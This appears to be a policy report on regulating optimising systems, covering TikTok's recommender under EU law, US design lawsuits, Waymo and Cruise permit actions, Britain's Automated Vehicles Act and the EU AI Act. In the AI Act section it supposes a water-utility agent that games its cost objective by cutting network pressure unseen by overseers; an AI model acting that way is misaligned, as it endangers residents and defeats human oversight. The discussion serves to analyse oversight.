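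The Commission concluded that TikTok's existing remedies fail because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission has kept its test methods secret so that platforms cannot tune their feeds to pass the tests. This is reasonable, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking the result. TikTok has the right to examine the evidence and challenge it.

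TikTok rejected the November finding as well. In a statement quoted in *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), the company called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience".

### Changing the objective

The Commission wants TikTok to recommend videos based on what users explicitly say they want to see, instead of inferring it from signals such as viewing time. It also wants simpler controls and regular tests of the recommender. TikTok sells advertising, so it makes money from viewing time. A spokesperson said that TikTok would have to change its business model in Europe (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*).

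Explicit preferences would probably help someone who lingers on upsetting videos but would never ask for them. They would be less help to a user with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. They are also scarce, since most people watch far more often than they adjust settings. TikTok could collect more by asking users questions, but it would choose the wording and timing. If it still judged its designers by total viewing time, they would have a reason to choose questions whose answers kept people watching.

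A simpler remedy would be to limit repetition. In the dieting example, a rule might prevent any sensitive topic from taking up more than 30% of a session. Someone would have to decide which topics are sensitive and label the videos correctly, and similar videos could evade the limit if they had different labels. But a regulator could check compliance with test accounts.

The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Martin reports that officials described the TikTok investigation as the direct inspiration for the proposal. If the final text kept the word "solely" without further detail, a platform might comply by giving explicit preferences a tiny weight in the score and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged.

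### Counting the wrong videos

TikTok already uses "dispersion" models, which are meant to avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that its rules permit but that may become harmful through repetition. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) finds that this measure does not match the evidence in TikTok's 2025 risk report.

TikTok rated the risks from online engagement "medium-high" before its safeguards and "medium" after them. To support the lower rating, it cited removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) reports that between July 2024 and March 2025, TikTok removed 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy and 57,325 under its dangerous challenges policy after users reported them. Dispersion applies only to videos that TikTok does not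 remove, so these numbers do not measure whether it works. In the dieting example, TikTok would remove no videos in either the first session or the eleventh.

TikTok also reported that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out certain keywords or hashtags by March 2025. This figure doesn't measure whether their feeds improved. A rise could mean that the tool is easier to find, or that more people dislike what they see.

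It would be more useful for TikTok to report how often users who watch one video about extreme dieting receive five more within the next 20, and to compare users with and without dispersion. It may already have the data for this comparison. According to an internal review described by Bloomberg and cited by Martin, TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A control group is the standard way to test whether a safeguard works, but it leaves some people unprotected. This group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after watching a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

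Documents from American lawsuits confirm that TikTok closely measures the effects of its safety tools. Chapman and Steinberg describe how its managers agreed to new screen-time tools on condition that the tools reduced viewing time by no more than 5%. Among users aged 13 to 17, the heaviest tenth spent more than 242 minutes a day on the app, so a 5% cut would have saved them about 12 minutes. One of the plaintiffs' experts reported that tests found a reduction of about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. These documents come mainly from the plaintiffs' filings, and the defendants object that they have not had a full chance to present their own evidence.

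TikTok set the 5% figure for screen-time tools, and those documents don't show that it applied the same figure to dispersion. But the dieting example shows how tightly such a limit would restrict any safeguard that conflicts with the objective. Cutting dieting videos from 87% to 30% of the feed would reduce viewing time by about 20%. If the company accepted a loss of only 5%, it could cut them only to 72%.

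### Preliminary findings and slow decisions

By early November 2026, the Commission had issued five preliminary findings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, and none had become a final finding of breach. The one about advertising transparency ended in December 2025 when TikTok made binding commitments. The other four, including both about the feed, remain open. Ströbele Romero notes that these proceedings have no fixed deadlines and that the Commission would rather fix the problem than impose a fine.

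The maximum fine is 6% of annual worldwide turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025, which would make the maximum about $11 billion. Actual fines have been far smaller. X received one of €120 million in December 2025. The Commission can also order interim measures during an investigation if users risk serious harm, and the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie argues that the Commission need not wait for a final decision.

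TikTok's competitors use similar feeds, so if TikTok alone had to stop using viewing time, some of its users might move to a rival that still used it. The Commission has been investigating rabbit holes on Instagram since May 2024 but has not reached a preliminary finding on this. In July 2026 it accused Meta of addictive design on Instagram and Facebook.

### American lawsuits over design

The United States has no equivalent of Articles 34 and 35. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so people who say social media harmed them often sue over the product's design instead. Hundreds of such cases are moving through state and federal courts. According to Chapman and Steinberg, the plaintiffs in the main group of federal cases include more than 40 state attorneys general.

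In January 2026, TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, settled the first case due for trial in the Californian state proceedings, but Meta and Google's YouTube went to trial. In March, a Los Angeles jury found both negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, half of it as punishment. Google said it would appeal. The same week, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law, in a case about child safety on its platforms. Meta disputed both verdicts.

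These trials can compensate people, which the Digital Services Act's fines do not. They have also forced companies to hand over internal records far more detailed than their European risk reports. However, Chapman and Steinberg found that the documents released by February 2026 revealed much more about screen-time tools and notifications than about recommender systems. Similarly, European officials told reporters that TikTok's recent settlement with Alabama "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

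A verdict also leaves the company to work out what to change. The $6 million award is tiny compared with Meta's and Google's revenues, and the jury did not set an amount for each extra hour of viewing. As with pricing software, damages would affect the ranking only if the companies built the expected cost into its objective, or if enough claims succeeded to make a redesign cheaper than paying damages. Causation is also difficult to prove, because a jury has to separate the effect of a feed from everything else in a teenager's life.

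### Addictive-feed laws and free speech

Some states have regulated feeds directly. A 2024 California law bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. This covers feeds that select or rank users' posts based on information about the viewer or their device, with exceptions such as material the viewer has expressly requested. New York passed a similar law the same year. Like the RealPage judgment, these laws restrict the data a system may use. A feed that complied could still maximise viewing time across all its users, but it could not use the fact that a child lingers on videos about dieting to choose what to show that child.

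NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged California's law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block the restrictions on feeds, but blocked a provision that hid like counts from minors by default. The court reasoned that whether an algorithm expresses anything depends on the facts about that algorithm, so NetChoice could not defeat the restrictions with a general challenge. Companies can still bring narrower challenges based on how their own feeds work.

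In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions to remove or demote posts under its own content standards as protected expression, much like a newspaper's choice of articles. But it expressly did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave.

Whether recommendations count as a company's own speech may also affect liability. In 2024, one federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it from a lawsuit over a dangerous challenge that its feed had shown to a 10-year-old girl. In 2025, another appeals court held that Section 230 did protect Facebook's ranking of users' posts. If recommendations are a company's own speech, the company may lose its immunity for them but gain a constitutional defence against laws that restrict them. That defence is weakest for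 a feed that only maximises engagement and applies no editorial standards of its own.

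## Driverless cars: permits, operating limits and recalls

Harm from a driverless car is easier to trace than harm from a recommendation feed, because the car's sensors record incidents such as driving into a construction site, and one company usually runs the whole fleet. Regulators can therefore respond within days, although some faults have come back after the company thought it had fixed them.

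### How the car chooses a path

A driverless car uses cameras, radar and lasers to locate the objects around it, and its software predicts where each one will move. In a common design, a planner then generates many possible paths several times a second. It scores each one on delay, collision risk and any traffic rules it would break, and the car follows the path with the best score. Developers write some of this scoring by hand and train the rest on recordings of driving.

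In the simplified example below, lower scores are better. The planner adds the seconds lost, the chance of a collision multiplied by a million, and a penalty for breaking a rule.

| Path | Seconds lost | Collision risk | Rule penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind a parked van | 90 | 1 | 0 | 91 |
| Cross a solid line to pass the van, road clear | 3 | 10 | 30 | 43 |
| Cross the line with a car approaching | 3 | 200 | 30 | 233 |
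| Follow slow police cars | 240 | 1 | 0 | 241 |
| Pass the police cars on the shoulder | 5 | 50 | 100 | 155 |

The driverless car's planner crosses the line to pass the van when the road is clear and waits when another car is coming, as most people would. If the rule against crossing the line were absolute, the driverless car would stay behind the van until someone moved the van.

In a traffic break, police officers drive slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. If a driverless car's software mistakes the police cars for ordinary slow traffic, its planner might pass them on the shoulder. Doubling the planner's penalty for driving on the shoulder might prevent this, but it could also leave the car stuck when an officer waves traffic onto the shoulder to get round a crash. The software has to recognise what the police are doing, and neither engineers nor legislators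 can list every way police, road crews or flood water might make a normal path unsafe.

Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, says its cars can contact a remote worker for information in unusual situations. This helps only if the software detects that the situation is unusual.

### Permits and crash reports

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no authority approves a model before it goes on sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not how well software drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and can order recalls, though companies usually start recalls themselves. Since 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

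States decide who may drive on their roads, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) does this for driverless cars by issuing permits. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules it adopted in April. A company must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and then apply to offer a commercial service. It must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one. It must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle, its software and its operations are safe.

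The mileage requirement is a weak test by itself. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.2 per 50,000 miles. A car three times as dangerous as a human driver would drive 50,000 miles without an injury crash more often than not. The DMV therefore has to rely mainly on the safety case, which the company writes.

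Companies must also tell the DMV their operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which the car is designed to drive. Until April the DMV could only suspend or revoke the permit of a company that broke the rules. It can now cut the size of a fleet, restrict its area, speed or hours, or require a person in the car.

The new rules also changed what companies report. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies no longer have to count disengagements, the times when the automated system switched off or a test driver took over. That count was a poor measure of safety, since a company could lower it by testing on easier roads. Companies now report system failures and immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and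 a person has to drive it away.

Companies must tell California's DMV whether several cars stopped at once, because cars that share software can fail together. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. The DMV previously learned of such incidents only from social media and the news.

During testing, companies must also report hard braking on faster roads. When the planner brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, the car loses only a few seconds, but the driver behind may not stop in time. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022.

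### Traffic tickets without a driver

California's rules left police officers with nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke the law, so in 2024 legislators created a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" addressed to the manufacturer. Officers have been able to issue these notices since July 2026, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The manufacturer must send each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car might injure someone. The DMV can then ask for video and driving data.

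The notices carry no fine, as Wheelfront points out, but a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a large company. The information in the notices matters more, because an illegal turn by one car may show how thousands of others with the same software would behave, and the DMV can respond by restricting the permit.

Local emergency officials can now also declare a temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter while a fire or police operation is under way. Companies must direct any cars already inside to leave within two minutes.

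### Recalling software

In a recall, a company tells NHTSA what the safety defect is, which vehicles have it and how it will fix them. The owner of an ordinary car usually has to take it to a garage, and many never do. Waymo owns its robotaxis and can send new software to all of them without NHTSA approving it first, sometimes before Waymo files the recall.

Some defects are easy to identify. In 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign after rounding errors shut down its driving software. The company recalled three vehicles and corrected the code. A driving behaviour is harder to correct because engineers have to change how the car responds in many slightly different situations and then find out whether the change worked.

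Waymo issued a recall because its cars had passed stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo said it had finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. Almost a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, and found that most of the reported incidents had happened after the date Waymo gave, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A larger fleet and closer attention may explain some of the later reports, but an effective fix should have prevented most of them.

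### Cruise loses its permit

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, allowed General Motors' subsidiary Cruise to run a commercial robotaxi service around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The Department of Motor Vehicles' only formal power was to take the whole fleet off the road, which it did not want to do, so it persuaded Cruise to halve the fleet.

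On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, which is usually the safe response to a minor crash.

The DMV said Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. A review commissioned by Cruise found that staff had meant to show the full video but had not mentioned the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports.

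Cruise never recovered its driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fine did. The DMV was able to act within weeks, without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault, because Cruise needed its continuing permission to operate. But the case also showed that a permit system relies heavily on the company's own account of what its cars did.

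### Waymo leaves the freeways

On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into construction zones on Californian freeways. Waymo paused its freeway rides and made changes. In June it also recalled almost its entire fleet because cars had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It later returned to the freeways.

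The problem also returned, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 9 November, three more cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass a police traffic break and drove briefly onto the shoulder. Waymo said that none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury.

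On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, though its cars could still use city streets. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

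Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November. Each appears to cover all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo had already installed new software by the time it filed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo still had no software fix for that problem at the end of November, and the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

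That operating limit stopped the incursions, which the changes made after May had failed to do. It also hurt the business much less than a suspension would have. In 2023 the DMV had to bargain with Cruise for a smaller fleet, but under the April 2026 rules it could remove one type of road from Waymo's permit.

The DMV says the restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its corrections work, which may be difficult. The 11 closed-lane incidents happened over 40 days, or about one every four days. If Waymo returned with unchanged software and drove as much as before, it would have about a 5% chance of going 11 days without an incident, so 11 such days would be fairly good evidence of some improvement. But Waymo would need about 110 days without an incident to show with the same confidence that the rate had fallen by 90%. KQED reports that the order covers testing as well as passenger service,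 so Waymo would have to gather its evidence from simulations, private tracks or other states.

### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

Two studies compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. The first is Waymo's own analysis. The second, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers.

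| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any in which someone was hurt | Any that a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Waymo's crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers' crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

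The two sets of crash records are hard to compare, mainly because robotaxi companies have had to report even slight contact, while human drivers often don't report crashes at all. Waymo therefore counts only crashes with injuries and assumes that police records miss 32% of those involving human drivers. Without the adjustment for missing records, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

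Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 977 incidents involving several companies' cars. They excluded about a quarter, mostly because the incident was not on a public road, was not really a crash or happened while a person was driving. They judged only 22% of the remaining 736 serious enough for an ordinary person to call the police. They found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. Although their judgements of seriousness were subjective, the similar results suggest that Waymo's method did not create the difference.

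The benefit varies by place. Waymo's injury-crash rate is between 0.5 and 0.9 in each of its five main areas, but its estimate of the rate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so a reduction measured in San Francisco may not carry over to a city with safer drivers. Teoh and colleagues found a much smaller reduction in San Francisco (35%) and none in Austin, where they had few crashes to compare.

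Gizmodo objects that Waymo employees helped write much of the research the company cites and that Waymo's cars have driven in easier conditions than most people do. Waymo replies that the papers are peer-reviewed and that researchers can download the data. Leaving freeways out of the figures for human drivers partly addresses the objection about easier conditions, but neither study tests the cars in snow, and Waymo's comparison does not adjust for time of day.

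Another bias is that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. This probably explains only a small part of the difference, because Waymo also found 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and that doesn't depend on who is in the car. A separate analysis of claims over 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re, found 90% fewer injury claims than for human drivers of recent models, so newer vehicles alone don't explain the result either.

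Deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Philip Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety, told The New Republic that Waymo would need to drive a billion miles before one was possible (*Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*). In Teoh and colleagues' data, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars were equally dangerous, they would have about a 6% chance of being involved in two or fewer.

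The group Impact NYC says Waymo's cars have more crashes with serious injuries or deaths than New York's for-hire vehicles, but the newsletter writer Andrew Miller rejects this claim. Waymo's figures imply about three such crashes in 271 million miles, so New York's for-hire drivers would need fewer than one in 90 million miles to do better. The two sides are probably counting different things. Waymo relies on police reports for this category and classes a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time.

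The evidence that Waymo has fewer injury crashes on city streets is strong. It has little bearing on the DMV's November decision, which concerned freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. Crash rates also leave out problems such as blocked fire engines.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has chosen to require prior approval for the driving itself. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must set safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver used in both American studies, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

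The higher standard is harder to check because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so their real crash rate cannot be calculated. Waymo already uses simulations to compare its software with a model of such a driver. A British regulator will face the same problem. It can examine how a car handles particular situations, but it cannot use national crash statistics to determine whether the car meets the standard.

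The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if satisfied that the vehicle can travel safely and legally without human control or monitoring in specified places and conditions. Each vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which remains responsible for how it drives. A service with nobody in charge inside the vehicle also needs a licensed operator. The government can fine these companies, order them to correct a fault, or suspend an authorisation. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information can face criminal charges, which would be relevant to a case like Cruise's.

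The Act also covers privately owned cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. The person who would otherwise be the driver becomes the "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. That person must still insure the car, keep it roadworthy and take over when the car signals. The immunity ends if the user fails to take control after enough warning. American robotaxis avoid the problem of handing over control because their passengers never have to drive.

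Most of the Act depends on detailed regulations, and the government aims to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it said it would bring forward small pilots of taxi- and bus-like services without a safety driver to spring 2026. California allowed driverless testing and commercial service in 2018 and has since rewritten its rules in response to failures. Britain can learn from those failures, but it has much less experience of enforcing its own rules.

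### Why regulators have managed more here

Institutions have gone through several cycles of spotting a risk, responding and checking the response for driverless cars. After the Cruise incidents, California gave its regulator powers to take measures less severe than suspension, and the regulator used one of these powers against Waymo about six months after they took effect. By comparison, the European Commission has yet to reach a final decision on TikTok's feed.

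Driverless cars are easier to regulate than rent-pricing software, partly because people can see a crash, whereas a renter cannot see what the rent would have been without the software. Decades of police records also allow regulators to compare the cars with human drivers. Waymo develops the driving software, owns the cars and runs the service, so regulators know whom to hold responsible, and the company can change every car at once. A regulator can also restrict a car to certain roads without understanding why its planning software failed.

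These advantages may weaken as the industry grows. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because no federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and they warn that reading every crash report by hand will become impractical. Privately owned driverless cars would be harder to remove from a type of road than a company's fleet. AI agents present a larger difficulty because one company may develop the model, another may adapt it and a third may choose its task. There is also no obvious equivalent of banning a car from freeways for an agent that works through websites.

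## The EU AI Act: product-safety law for systems that change in use

European law has long required manufacturers of lifts, toys and medical devices to show that a product is safe for its stated purpose before they sell it. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, extends this approach to software, including AI agents. A lift works much the same way in its tenth year as in its first, but an optimising system may not, because its manufacturer knows the goal but cannot always predict how the system will pursue it.

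### From stated purpose to CE mark

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". Those outputs include predictions, recommendations and decisions. Most optimising systems meet this definition, even if nobody has written their objective down.

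Most of the Act's duties, however, apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are either part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, as many medical devices do, or have a use listed in the Act's Annex III. The annex includes recruitment, credit scoring and safety components in critical infrastructure (digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity). It leaves out trading programs, rent-setting software and recommendation feeds, although the Digital Services Act regulates feeds. Driverless cars come under vehicle-approval law, which the EU is meant to bring into line with the Act.

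The Act's "provider" is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name.

| Step | What the provider of a high-risk system must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose | Describe the intended use, including its context and conditions | 3, 13 |
| Assess risks | Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and keep doing so throughout the system's life | 9 |
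| Document | Record the design and testing, and make the system log events automatically | 11, 12 |
| Allow human oversight | Enable people to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | 14 |
| Ensure robustness | Achieve suitable accuracy and security, and resistance to errors and faults | 15 |
| Declare conformity | Assess the system against these requirements, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark | 43, 47, 48 |
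| Monitor after sale | Collect data on how the system performs in use | 72 |
| Report | Notify the national authority of serious incidents | 73 |

For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. A CE mark on an AI system for a water utility would therefore mean that its provider had judged it compliant, and an authority might not check the system until something went wrong.

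Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider normally has up to 15 days to report an incident, but the limit is 10 days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure.

### General-purpose models

A language model has no single intended purpose, so legislators wrote separate duties for the companies that develop general-purpose models. Each developer must document how it trained and tested its model and give information to companies that build products on it. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

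A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring how they are managed, and providing assurance. The developer must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code concentrates on dangers such as large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so a developer could follow it fully without considering how its model might affect a town's water.

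### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties on high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans, such as on AI that causes significant harm through manipulation | In force since February 2025. A ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. |
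| General-purpose models | In force since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. |
| Transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI | In force since August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that need an outside safety check | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

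The duty to report serious incidents already formally applies, but it has no practical effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the article that defines them.

Systems that reach the market before the new dates stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. A supplier that sells one copy in time can sell more copies of the same design under the exemption. For ordinary machines, this sensibly avoids retesting old models. But an agent's behaviour can change a great deal while its design stays the same, so an early agent might remain exempt for years. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

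### Is a water utility's energy agent high-risk?

Suppose a software company sells an agent that runs a water utility's pumps. The utility tells it to cut the electricity bill while keeping the pressure at the network's sensors above 3 bar. The pumps use 40 megawatt-hours a day, half at a daytime price of €150 per megawatt-hour and half at a night price of €70, so the daily bill is €4,400. The agent reduces the bill to €3,200 by filling the reservoirs at night, which moves 15 megawatt-hours to the cheaper hours.

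Then the agent finds that it can save another €640 a day by lowering the pressure at the sensors from 5 bar to 3. All the sensors are in low-lying streets. Pressure falls by about 1 bar for every 10 metres of height, so a street 25 metres above a sensor now gets 0.5 bar instead of 2.5. That is too little for firefighters, and if a pump fails, the pressure could drop far enough for dirty groundwater to leak into the pipes. The agent has followed its instructions exactly, and no alarm sounds.

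Whether this agent is high-risk depends on whether it is a "safety component". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) exclude from this category systems that only optimise the cost or efficiency of infrastructure and do not directly protect it. An AI pressure sensor for a water network would qualify, but a program that cuts the cost of pumping probably would not.

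The July amendments wrote a similar exclusion into the Act, for systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of things like performance optimisation. However, under the same amendments, a system is a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. An agent that controls the pumps probably meets this test, because it could cut off or contaminate the supply. An introductory paragraph of the original Act supports the opposite reading, because it describes safety components as systems that the infrastructure can function without. An article should outweigh an introductory paragraph, but no court has ruled on the point.

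An agent that only recommended a pumping schedule to an engineer would probably not count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of official examples, counts AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk but excludes software that only analyses traffic. It also excludes a program that forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid. The Commission accepts that bad forecasts could affect the grid's stability, but excludes the program because there is no direct link between it and the harm. This distinction is doubtful when operators follow a program's advice almost automatically, as they may once it has been right for a few months.

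Two further conditions narrow the category, which McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls a "narrow gateway". The draft guidelines treat a system as high-risk only if a national government has designated its user as a critical entity, so the same agent could be high-risk in a large city and unregulated in a small town. The guidelines also take account of any independent backup that would prevent the harm. This gives utilities a reason to install one, such as a controller that restores the pressure automatically. But if that controller relied on the same low-lying sensors, it would miss the problem too.

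### Who the provider is

The software company is the provider because it sells the agent under its own name. The developer of the underlying language model has only the separate duties for general-purpose models. The Act calls the utility the "deployer", though other writers use that word for the software company.

The roles change if the utility does the work itself. If an engineer connects a general office agent to the pumps, the utility has given the agent a new, high-risk purpose and becomes its provider, with all the duties in the first table. The office agent's supplier must help by sharing documents, known faults and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

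The European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk from the start if its supplier advertised it for every kind of task without consistently excluding high-risk ones. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material shows one, such as the product running pumps. The Commission's guidelines also treat linked agents as one system, so a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a high-risk task into parts that look harmless.

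The provider also writes the intended purpose, and for an optimising system it has to choose how broad to make it. "Reduce energy costs while maintaining service" covers almost anything the agent might try, so the provider would have to consider the risks of all those actions. "Move pumping to cheaper hours" is much easier to assess, but the provider would have to prevent the agent from changing the pressure. A system with the narrower purpose is safer but probably saves less money.

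### A method nobody assessed

Suppose the provider assessed only the move to night pumping. Article 9 covers known or reasonably foreseeable risks. Most water engineers would expect an energy-saving program to try lower pressure, so the provider probably broke the rule by ignoring that possibility. A stranger method might have been impossible to foresee. The provider would then have done nothing wrong at first, but it would have to reassess the risks once its monitoring revealed the method.

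Someone has to notice the problem before the agent can be stopped. Article 14 requires the provider to design the agent so that a person can oversee and stop it, but the person at this utility sees a falling bill and normal sensor readings. The utility must stop using the agent if it has reason to think the agent is dangerous, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this duty as absolute. However, the utility may have no such reason until residents on the hill complain.

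Article 73 might not help either. It would require the provider to report the incident if people fell seriously ill, but two weeks of weak pressure that harmed nobody would probably not count, because the disruption would be reversible. California requires more of driverless-car companies, which must report a car that gets stuck in a traffic lane even if nobody is hurt.

The Act also requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. It is unclear whether the agent's discovery is such a change. Nobody has updated the software or given the agent a new goal, so a provider could argue that nothing has been modified. An authority could reply that the system now behaves in a way the original assessment did not cover. If the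 authority were right, an agent that found new methods every week might need a new assessment each time.

### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) offers a partial solution for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change is not a substantial modification, and needs no new assessment, if the provider described it in the technical documentation at the time of the original assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has a more developed version called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA accepted an early plan in 2020 for software that guides users in taking ultrasound images of the heart, and Congress wrote the idea into law in 2022.

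| | Article 43(4) of the AI Act | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-risk systems that keep learning after sale | Medical devices, including those whose AI the manufacturer updates by hand |
| What the company writes | The planned changes to the system and its performance | The specific changes, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks |
| Who checks the plan | For critical infrastructure, the provider itself | The FDA, before sale |

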